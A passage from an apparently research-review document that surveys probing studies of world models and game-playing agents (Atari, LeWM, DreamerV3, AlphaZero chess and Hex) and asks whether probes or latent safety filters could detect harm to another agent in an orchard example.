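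The latent state probably contained the ball even though the decoder did not draw it. The agent still averaged about 359 points in Breakout, against 383 for a version without the decoder, and it could hardly have done so without information about where the ball was. The decoder probably left the ball out because drawing it would have reduced its loss very little. When Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder's loss in Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and much better from 25, while playing strength showed no clear trend. A blurred picture is therefore poor evidence that the latent state lacks a feature, and a sharp one may only reflect the added loss. Finding out what an ordinary MuZero drops would require training a probe on its frozen network.

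### What happens to irrelevant information in memory

The effect of reward-driven training on useless information is easier to see in agents without a world model. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action from all the agent's observations so far. They measured the mutual information between each network's memory and the belief, which is the exact probability distribution over hidden states given the same observations. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another.

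In the T-Maze task, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, then walks along a corridor and must turn the right way at the end. With a corridor of length 50, the belief contains 6.67 bits, and the memories of the best agents reached about 6.5. The team then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the maze or the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the agent's memory held more information about the maze and less about the drifting variables. Both trends continued long after the agent was acting optimally.

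The useless information didn't disappear, though. With four drifting variables, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because they varied so much more. B's apples would probably be harder to filter out than these variables, since they come from the same trees as A's and any record of the trees carries some information about them. So training on value alone seems to remove irrelevant facts slowly and incompletely, and a probe could still find B's loss as a by-product. However, neither the maze nor the drifting variables represent another agent's interests.

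### Predicting the next latent state

TD-MPC2 and LeWM compare their prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes from the next observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a simple version of this loss, which EfficientZero adds to MuZero:

$$\lVert z_{t+1} - M(z_t, a_t)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the dynamics model. On its own, the loss allows the collapse that clipping guards against in DreamerV3, with an encoder that outputs one vector for everything. TD-MPC2 avoids this by also predicting rewards and values, so it has a reason to keep B's loss if the loss affects A's return or helps to predict something that does. LeWM instead has a term that spreads its latent states out into a bell-shaped distribution. They then have to vary with something, but the term doesn't specify what, and B's basket competes for space with everything else that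 changes predictably.

LeWM is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a type of model that learns by predicting representations instead of pixels. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, warn that a JEPA can predict accurately without recovering the variables that actually drive its environment. They analyse the objective

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big] - \lambda H(z_t),$$

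in which $H$ is the entropy of the latent state and prevents the collapse to a single vector. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best solution recovers each underlying variable separately, up to a reordering and an invertible rescaling of each. One condition is that the observation fully determines the state. Another is that, for $d$ variables, there are at least $2d+1$ actions whose effects differ enough from one another.

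An orchard would not easily meet either condition. The image doesn't determine who owns a tree, so the theorem doesn't cover ownership. An agent with nine actions has enough for at most four variables, and B's basket could be one of those variables only if most of the actions affected B in distinct ways. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may recover more than the theorem guarantees.

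*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares training on reward with training on prediction in a simulated jet engine, where deposits partly hide slowly growing wear. The agent can clear the deposits by maintenance. An encoder trained with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, tracked the deposits, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the wear. A JEPA, trained on prediction, recovered the wear better but did not capture the deposits. Training PPO on top of a pretrained, frozen JEPA matched the reward of ordinary PPO and preserved more information about the wear.

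Each objective therefore lost a variable that the other kept. A shared resource that runs down slowly resembles the wear, so a probe for depletion might work better on a predictive model than on a purely reward-trained one. But this analogy rests on one simulator, and both of its variables are physical.

### Does a general agent have to model everything?

A theorem seems to avoid these uncertainties. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training. They assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a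 choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed on each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Anyone who can query this agent's policy can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the action is shaking a tree, and we want the probability that an apple falls. We ask the agent to shake the tree 50 times and let it choose whether to aim for an apple falling at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these results, so we can see which one it chose. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. If its choice switches when $k$ is near 15, the probability is about 15/50, or 0.3.

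For $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.105 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the maximum error is 0.021, twice the probability itself. So an agent can meet the theorem's standard while encoding almost nothing about rare events, which usually include harm and theft. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn a model.

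The larger gap is that the theorem assumes competence at goals about every part of the environment, including goals such as "B's basket holds eight apples". An agent that only gathers apples for itself may be very bad at those goals. If B's basket never affects the trees or A, a policy that ignores the basket can be optimal for every goal about A's own harvest. That policy stays the same however the basket fills or empties, so no set of queries could recover the basket's behaviour from it. The theorem would predict a model of B's basket only in an agent that is good at goals involving the basket.

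Even for an agent with such broad goals, the theorem shows only that its policy as a whole encodes the environment's dynamics. It doesn't show that a single latent state contains B's loss in a readable form, or that the agent uses that information to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. But the goals in this version still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not model the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) similarly finds that different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour, so without further assumptions, good performance doesn't guarantee that an agent models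 those dynamics correctly. These results therefore guarantee very little about whether an agent models ownership, which it never observes directly.

### What a reader of the latent state can't recover

Once an encoder has merged two situations, no probe can separate them again. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state this as a proposition about safety filters, which are rules that accept or refuse an agent's planned action. Let $x$ be the true situation, $g(x)$ the observation and $E$ the encoder, so that the latent state is $\Phi(x) = E(g(x))$. Let $r$ be any function of the latent state and the action $u$. Then

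$$\Phi(x) = \Phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(\Phi(x), u) = r(\Phi(x'), u).$$

Since $r$ depends on $x$ only through $\Phi(x)$, it has the same value at $x$ and $x'$ when $\Phi(x) = \Phi(x')$. If an action is harmful in $x$ and harmless in $x'$, any function of $\Phi(x)$ is then wrong about one of them. This holds for linear and nonlinear probes of any size. For an RSSM, $x$ must include the history that produced the memory.

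If two states give the same observation, $g(x) = g(x')$, then they also get the same encoding, $\Phi(x) = \Phi(x')$. No encoder can therefore recover information that the observation lacks, such as the presence of a hazard that a robot's camera cannot see. A second encoder can add only information that is in the observation but that the first encoder discarded.

Real latent states are long vectors of decimals, and two of them almost never match exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If one cell holds 60 safe actions and one dangerous action, and another holds 40 safe actions and no dangerous ones, the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse those 60 safe actions in order to refuse the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues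 prove that any such filter that refuses every dangerous action must also refuse at least the share of safe actions given by the overlap.

### Three places to add the labels

Mootz and colleagues used these measures to compare three ways of giving a system safety labels. Their agent steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the separate readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The world model learned to predict its next latent state and to infer which actions had been taken.

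In the first design, the researchers left the world model unchanged and trained a classifier on its latent states, as one would train a nonlinear probe. In the second, they added hazard prediction to the world model's loss. In the third, they kept the original world model for planning and trained a separate encoder on the labels alone. They set each filter's threshold so that it should accept no more than 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

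| Where the labels enter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| World model's own loss | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The original world model kept almost no information about the block. Changing the block's position within a pair of scenes changed the latent state by about 0.001% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, compared with 1.1% for the jointly trained model and 88% for the separate encoder. This is probably because the block never moves and rarely reveals which action the agent took, so recording it would have helped little with either of the model's training tasks.

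The overall error rate does not show this. The classifier on the frozen model met its 2% target for hazards in general, because it could avoid most wall contacts using the ball's position and speed, yet it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A probe for harm could similarly score well on common harms that follow from A's own movements but miss every case that depends on B. Testing it on matched pairs that differ only in B's situation would reveal this failure.

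Two of the three filters also made the planner reach fewer goals. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. It reached 39% of the goals with the filter on the frozen model and 32% with the filter on the jointly trained model, mostly because these filters stopped it too often. With the filter on the separate encoder, it reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of its episodes ended in contact.

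Adding labels to the world model's loss may work better in other settings than it did here. Mootz and colleagues tried only one environment and one weight for the added loss, and they trained the joint model only once. The separate encoder also had a different architecture from the other two, so where the labels were used may not explain the whole difference. Their hazard is a collision of the agent's own ball, which is a physical event and at most a stand-in for harm to someone else.

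The three designs also test different things in the orchard example. Only the classifier on the frozen model tests whether ordinary training made the model keep B's loss. Adding the label to the training objective produces a different model, which may represent B's loss only because the researcher trained it to. A separate encoder tests whether the observations contained the information. If the encoder can predict B's loss and the classifier on the frozen model can't, the world model has probably discarded the information or stored it in a form that the classifier can't read. If both fail, A may never have observed enough to predict B's loss.

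## What has been decoded from the latent states of world models?

Researchers have decoded positions, speeds and scores from frozen world models. These are not morally relevant features, but they suggest which kinds of facts can be decoded from a world model. Facts that are clear from a single image are usually easy to decode, while facts that depend on earlier images are harder. Imagined states can be badly wrong even when a probe decodes observed states almost perfectly.

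### Balls, paddles and scores in two Atari games

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Neither is an RSSM. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens, one for each square of a four-by-four grid, and a transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next image by starting from noise and removing it, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again. Zhang saved the activations of these networks, layer by layer, for 10,000 frames per game and took the true values from the game's memory. For each variable, Zhang then trained a ridge regression and a small MLP. In Breakout, the best layers gave these $R^2$ scores:

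| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

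The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence about either model, because a probe on the raw image does just as well. The ball results are more informative, because the probe on raw pixels could not recover the ball's position. The pixels are the models' only source for that position, so training seems to have put the ball's horizontal position into a form that a weighted sum can recover.

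The size of the improvement is less certain. Scores as low as −0.5 or −1.3 suggest that the control probes fitted noise in their training frames. Stronger regularisation would probably have brought the controls closer to the trained models.

The ball's vertical position was much harder to read. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.58, which means its typical error was about 65% of the standard deviation of the ball's height, and the MLP barely improved on that. In Pong, a simpler scene without bricks, linear probes for the ball's position reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND.

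Probe results in DIAMOND depended heavily on the choice of layer. In Breakout, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 on one layer after the bottleneck, while an MLP scored 0.91 on the same layer. A researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball's position. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 on that layer, so the way a layer encodes information can differ between games even within one architecture.

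The choice of layer hardly mattered in IRIS. Probes on the image encoder alone scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. So the probes mostly measured how IRIS encodes an image rather than what it has learned about how the game unfolds. Zhang notes that probes on single frames may miss information the transformer stores about time.

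Zhang reports five-fold cross-validation but does not state whether all the frames of an episode stayed in the same fold. If the frames were assigned at random, many test frames had near-duplicates in the training data, and the scores are too high. The shuffled-label control cannot detect this problem, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between the labels of neighbouring frames. The network with random weights gives some reassurance, because its activations for neighbouring frames should also be similar, yet its probes failed. Near-duplicates alone therefore don't seem to produce a high score. The problem could be more serious for theft, because one theft may span several adjacent frames, and a probe could then recognise the episode instead of the act.

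### Shifting the hidden state

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the directions that the linear probes found. The test adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Zhang then measured how far the predicted distribution over the next tokens moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the transformer's layer 5, the correlation between the size of the shift and this divergence was 0.97 for both coordinates of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and that the probes had not merely found correlates.

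The correlation does not support that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. The divergence is zero when $\alpha$ is zero and cannot be negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly as $\alpha^2$ along any direction that affects the output. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero upwards, an exact $\alpha^2$ curve has a correlation of about 0.97 with $\alpha$. Zhang reports no control with random directions, which would have shown whether the probe's directions are special.

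The sizes of the effects are more informative than the correlations. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 along the paddle's direction and 0.002 along the ball's, so the predictions were about 16 times as sensitive to the paddle's direction. But without random directions for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than an arbitrary shift would cause. The experiment also measured only how much the predictions changed. A stricter test would shift the hidden state towards "ball further right" and check whether the model then predicts a ball further right.

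In a second experiment, Zhang replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn. Replacing the token that covered part of the score and the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. IRIS therefore depends on that part of the image, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the bricks. The same problem would arise in the orchard example if one token covered both the trees and the neighbour's basket.

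### Positions and angles in LeWorldModel

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduced LeWM and probed it in three environments. In Two-Room, a dot moves between two rooms. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube. LeWM's latent state for an image has only 192 numbers. DINO-WM, one of the comparison models, takes its latent states from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on 142 million images.

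The scores below are correlations between the predicted and true values, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Variable | LeWM, linear | LeWM, MLP | DINO-WM, linear | DINO-WM, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: agent's position | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
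| Cube: cube's position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube: horizontal angle of the arm's tip | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| Cube: cube's horizontal angle | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Cube: speed of the arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.763 | 0.852 |

Probes recover positions accurately from LeWM's latent states in all three environments, but they can barely recover the angles of the cube and of the arm's tip. The two failures may have different causes. Probes on DINO-WM's latent states can recover the angle of the arm's tip, so the images contain information about it, and LeWM has either discarded that information or stored it in a form that neither probe can decode.

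No method recovers the cube's angle well. This includes a third model, PLDM, which resembles LeWM but has a more complicated loss. Maes and colleagues suggest that fine rotational detail is hard to encode in a compact latent state. Another possible reason is that a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the image doesn't determine its angle. The T-shaped block looks different at every angle, and its angle is easy to decode. If symmetry is the cause, no encoder that sees only the current image could do better.

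In DINO-WM, an MLP on DINOv2 features predicts the speed of the arm's joints with a correlation of 0.85. This is suspiciously high, because DINOv2 encodes one still image at a time, and a still image shows no motion. The most likely explanation is that a scripted controller produced the recordings. Such a controller tends to move the arm at similar speeds in similar poses, so a probe can infer speed from pose. This probe would probably fail if a different controller moved the arm. A probe for theft could similarly learn where thefts usually happen in the recordings instead of learning to detect theft itself.

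The conclusion also depends on how success is measured. The linear probe on DINO-WM has a correlation of 0.83 for the angle of the arm's tip, but its mean squared error is 3.3. Probes that recovered almost nothing have errors of about 1. Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset, so predictions can correlate highly with the true values without being close to them.

Readable information also does not guarantee good planning. In Two-Room, LeWM and PLDM both have a linear correlation of 0.996 for the agent's position. But *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that LeWM reaches only 87% of its goals, compared with 97% for PLDM. Maes and colleagues attribute the gap to LeWM's dynamics model or to its planner.

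Gao and Xu's variant of LeWM predicts several future latent states directly instead of one step at a time. In Push-T, this change lowered the linear probe's correlation for the block's angle from 0.902 to 0.828 but raised the MLP probe's from 0.990 to 0.995, so whether the variant represents the angle better than LeWM depends on the probe.

### Why velocity is harder than position

Velocity is the simplest example of something a single image does not show. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared how well probes recover positions and velocities from DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. The three tasks were swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. For each combination of model and task, they trained four copies on images and four on the simulator's true state, which includes the velocities. They then collected 1,000 episodes per task using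 random actions and trained MLP probes on the resulting latent states.

They express each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels:

$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the probe}}{\text{mean absolute error of the control}} .$$

Position errors were between 0% and 7% in most conditions and differed little between models trained on images and models trained on true states. Velocity errors were between 3% and 22% and were clearly larger for the models trained on images. They also grew when the cart or pole was moving fast.

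On the cart-and-pole task, reducing the input of TD-MPC2 and LeWM from three frames to one raised the velocity error from about 10% to about 130%, which is worse than the control. When the models instead received the true velocity along with the image, the error fell to between 1% and 2%. The models can therefore represent velocity well, but they have difficulty inferring it from images.

For LeWM trained on images, the velocity probe takes three consecutive latent vectors as input, because each vector encodes a single frame. The probe can then compare the frames, so its success doesn't show that any single latent state contains the velocity. An RSSM, such as the one in DreamerV3, can combine frames in its memory $h$ before the probe is applied, but DreamerV3's velocity error on the cart-and-pole task was 9.5%, similar to the 11.5% for TD-MPC2 and 10.2% for LeWM.

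### Checking the imagined states

A probe on observed states tests the encoder and, in an RSSM, the memory, but not whether the model predicts well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions after an initial run of observations. Different true states must have different latent states, and predicting the next latent state must give the same result as stepping the environment and then encoding what happened.

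To measure the second condition, they introduce latent rollout consistency, or LRC. After replaying the first $H$ recorded actions of an episode in the model, they compare the imagined latent state $\hat z_H$ with the one that the model infers from the real observations and actions, $z_H = h(x_{\leq H}, a_{<H})$, where $h$ here stands for the whole encoder and not the RSSM's memory. The score is the $R^2$ between the two across all episodes:

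$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. DreamerV3's predictions involve chance, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider average 500 rollouts from the same starting state.

The results for the cart-and-pole task show how little reward and accurate prediction have to do with each other. The maximum reward is about 1,000:

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
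|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
| LeWM | One image and true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

Given one image and the true velocity, TD-MPC2 earns nearly as much reward as it does with the full state, and a probe can decode the velocity from its latent state with an error below 2%. After 30 imagined steps, however, its rollouts are hardly more accurate than always predicting the average. LeWM's rollouts from the same input stay accurate, but LeWM earns little reward because swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps.

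TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor rollouts because its reward, value and policy networks compensate for them. When the researchers removed these networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone, models trained on true states still earned about 900 in the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. Models trained on images earned only about 550 and 400, respectively.

The pattern also appeared in a much larger TD-MPC2 model, with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks. Reward and LRC after 30 steps were uncorrelated across the tasks (−0.11). Rollouts also tended to be less accurate in tasks with more state variables, even though this model received true states instead of images. An orchard with several agents and dozens of apples has many more variables than a cart and a pole, so its rollouts could become inaccurate sooner.

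Even a high LRC could be misleading about a morally relevant feature, because the score weights each latent coordinate by how much it varies. Suppose the coordinates for B's basket account for 1% of the total variance. A model that always predicted their average values, but predicted everything else perfectly, would still have an LRC of 99%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also use a second measure that avoids this problem. They apply the probes to the imagined latent states and compare the decoded values with the simulator's true ones. The two measures largely agreed across their models (a rank correlation of 0.81). In the orchard, the second measure could be computed for B's basket alone. However, a probe trained on observed states may itself make mistakes on imagined ones.

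### A perfect probe on a broken model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also constructed cases in which probes cannot detect that a model is broken. For the cart-and-pole task, they used a planner that tries random action sequences in the true simulator rather than in a learned world model. They corrupted one part of the system at a time, adding noise of up to 50% of each variable's normal scale.

In the first case, the latent state was the true state, and the noise affected only the transitions that the planner used to look ahead. Probes still decoded every variable with an $R^2$ of 1, while the planner's reward and its LRC fell together. The linear probe's score was guaranteed because the latent state already contained the variables being decoded. The result still shows that probe accuracy can stay perfect while a model's predictions get worse, because a probe uses only the latent state at one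 moment.

In the second case, the researchers first scrambled the state with a nonlinear function that can be undone exactly. Linear probes did poorly even before the researchers added noise to the transitions. Nonlinear probes scored 1 throughout, and the reward again fell with the LRC.

The third case had exact transitions but a noisy encoder. Small errors in the starting state grew during the rollout, so the LRC collapsed, while the probe scores and often the reward stayed high. A low LRC alone therefore doesn't show which part of the model is faulty.

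Results from a real RSSM show a similar gap between observed and imagined states. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Atari study, trained DreamerV3 on images of a geometric shape in front of unrelated video. The agent's actions changed the object's shape, size and colour, while its position was random at every step.

DreamerV3 encoded the position almost perfectly, even though position was useless for predicting anything, but its information about the object's shape collapsed over 15 imagined steps. The team's own model, which mainly reconstructs the parts of the image that the agent can affect or predict, retained shape, size and colour almost perfectly over the same 15 steps. Changing which parts of the image a model reconstructs can therefore keep a feature readable in imagined states.

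Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, give a more specific account of how rollouts fail over long horizons. They argue that world models' rollouts tend to be kinematic, meaning that they continue a motion without modelling what causes it to change. If something similar happens with resources, a rollout might extend the recent trend in the number of apples and miss the point at which the patch stops regrowing.

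### From blocks and carts to baskets and owners

The number of apples on a tree or in B's basket is the feature most like those researchers have already decoded, because it is visible and changes with events that the model has to predict. The Pong results include one comparable variable, the height of the opponent's paddle, which is also a physical fact about another player. A probe for the number of apples in B's basket therefore has a reasonable chance of success if the basket is in view and fills enough of the image. But as the results for Breakout's paddle show, it should also beat a probe on the raw pixels, because otherwise its success would show only that the apples are easy to count in the image.

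The probing targets in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* include a yes-or-no label for whether a robot is holding an object. Holding is a physical stand-in for ownership, but the two differ in the cases that matter, such as when a thief holds the apple. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) reports probes for changes in the physical state as well as for the state itself. A similar probe could detect a drop in the number of apples in B's basket, though it would also need to identify who caused the drop.

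Ownership, like velocity, depends on what happened earlier. The models recover velocity less accurately than position, even though velocity requires only a few recent frames. Ownership of a tree may depend on who planted it, a single event hundreds of steps ago. None of these experiments tests whether a world model retains a fact that has been invisible for that long, so they provide almost no evidence for or against world models representing ownership.

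The results are least encouraging for measuring harm with two imagined rollouts. That method requires the model to predict B's basket correctly under both A's act and the default, for long enough that the loss appears. Models trained on images often drift within 30 steps, even when predicting only a cart and a pole. Before trusting the difference between the two rollouts, a researcher would have to replay recorded episodes, some in which A takes the apples and some in which A leaves them, and check that the basket decoded from the rollout matches the real one.

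## What have probes found inside game-playing agents?

Board games and puzzles let researchers probe for more abstract features than the position of a cart. Whether a queen is in danger depends on what the other player could do next, and whether a box will reach its target depends on what the agent will do over dozens of moves. Probes have recovered both kinds of feature, but from agents with no learned world model. AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead using the true rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learns a model. Researchers therefore probed the latent states of networks that choose or predict moves. Every feature concerns the game itself, so none of the results below is about a morally relevant feature.

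### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a tree search uses both. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether human chess concepts can be predicted from the 16,384 activations after each of the network's 20 layers. They repeated the test on copies of the network from different points in a million-step training run.

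Each concept could be computed from the position, so a program could supply the labels. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose hand-written evaluation function scores features such as king safety and threats. The team wrote 116 more, including forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. They took an average of fewer than two positions per game from 100,000 human games, so few test positions could have had near-duplicates in the training data.

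The probes were linear and sparse. For a concept with a numerical value, they minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w\cdot z_i + b - c_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j| + \lambda |b| ,$$

where $z_i$ is the layer's activations for position $i$ and $c_i$ is the concept's value. Ridge regression makes all the weights smaller, but this penalty sets most of them to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. As controls, the team also trained probes on the raw input and on random labels.

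Many concepts became readable quite suddenly, starting at around 32,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score with an $R^2$ above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. The input lists only where the pieces are, so the network must compute what the opponent could do. The threat it represents is to the agent itself, so it is at most a stand-in for harm to anyone else.

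A few other concepts scored close to zero in every layer, and low scores were especially common for concepts about pawns. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for the difference in material peaked in early layers and then declined. The later layers had either discarded this information or encoded it nonlinearly, so probing only the last layer would have underestimated what the network computes.

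Some low scores are probably due to the probe rather than the network. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations, one per square, that marks a queen the opponent can capture. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where this happens often, and so miss cases that the network marks clearly. Similarly, a sparse probe for theft could cover only the trees that the agent robs most often.

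Other errors come from how the label is defined. The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out an imminent capture because Stockfish's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account. Similarly, if a harm label stops counting too early, a probe could appear to be wrong because the latent state reflects losses that the label leaves out.

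McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The network may encode something that merely accompanies a concept. Changing one concept to see what happens is also difficult, because chess concepts depend on one another. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king.

### From encoding to use in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) added a test of whether an agent can use the concepts that probes detect. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board by filling cells. One of their nine concepts is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

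For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained linear probes on each layer. To control for the probe's own capacity, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes on the rearranged boards. These boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. The score, called selectivity, is the accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy on the rearranged ones.

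The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In the test for the bridge, the opponent attacks the connection, and the agent loses unless it fills the remaining cell. By the end of training, the agent could use every connecting pattern to win. It usually began to pass these tests before the probes improved. The tree search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network then learned to imitate the search.

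An agent that searches may therefore use a concept that its network doesn't yet encode, much as a planner could work out the harm to B by comparing rollouts. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether what the network encodes affects how the agent plays. They note that they never checked whether the agent misplays a pattern on the boards where the probe fails to recognise it.

### Concepts without human labels

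Both studies could find only concepts that people had already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for others in AlphaZero by comparing lines of play from its search. For a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and a clearly worse one. They then searched for a sparse vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v\cdot z^{+}_t \;\geq\; v\cdot z^{-}_t \quad\text{for every step } t,$$

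where $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are the latent states along the preferred and the worse line. (The condition needs a margin in practice, because a vector of zeros also satisfies it.) The direction $v$ then stands for something that the preferred line has more of throughout. With the inequality reversed, it stands for something that the preferred line avoids.

Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed the team's two filters. For the first, the team picked positions that exemplified each vector and trained an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero to imitate the final version on them. They kept a vector only if this training helped the weaker copy choose the final version's move in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the vectors. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because latent states from human games could account for them as well as states from AlphaZero's own games could.

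Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per round for three players and 16 for the fourth, so the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Since no comparison group studied unrelated positions, the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts.

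Finding a direction for harm with this method would still require labels. AlphaZero prefers one line to another because that line is more likely to win, so the vectors pick out things that help it win. To find a direction for B's losses, a researcher would have to label the rollouts in which B loses apples and contrast them with rollouts in which B does not.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of label

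In 2023, a study of the board game Othello showed how much a probe's result can depend on the wording of its labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with the sole task of predicting a legal next move. It received no picture of the board and no reward for winning.

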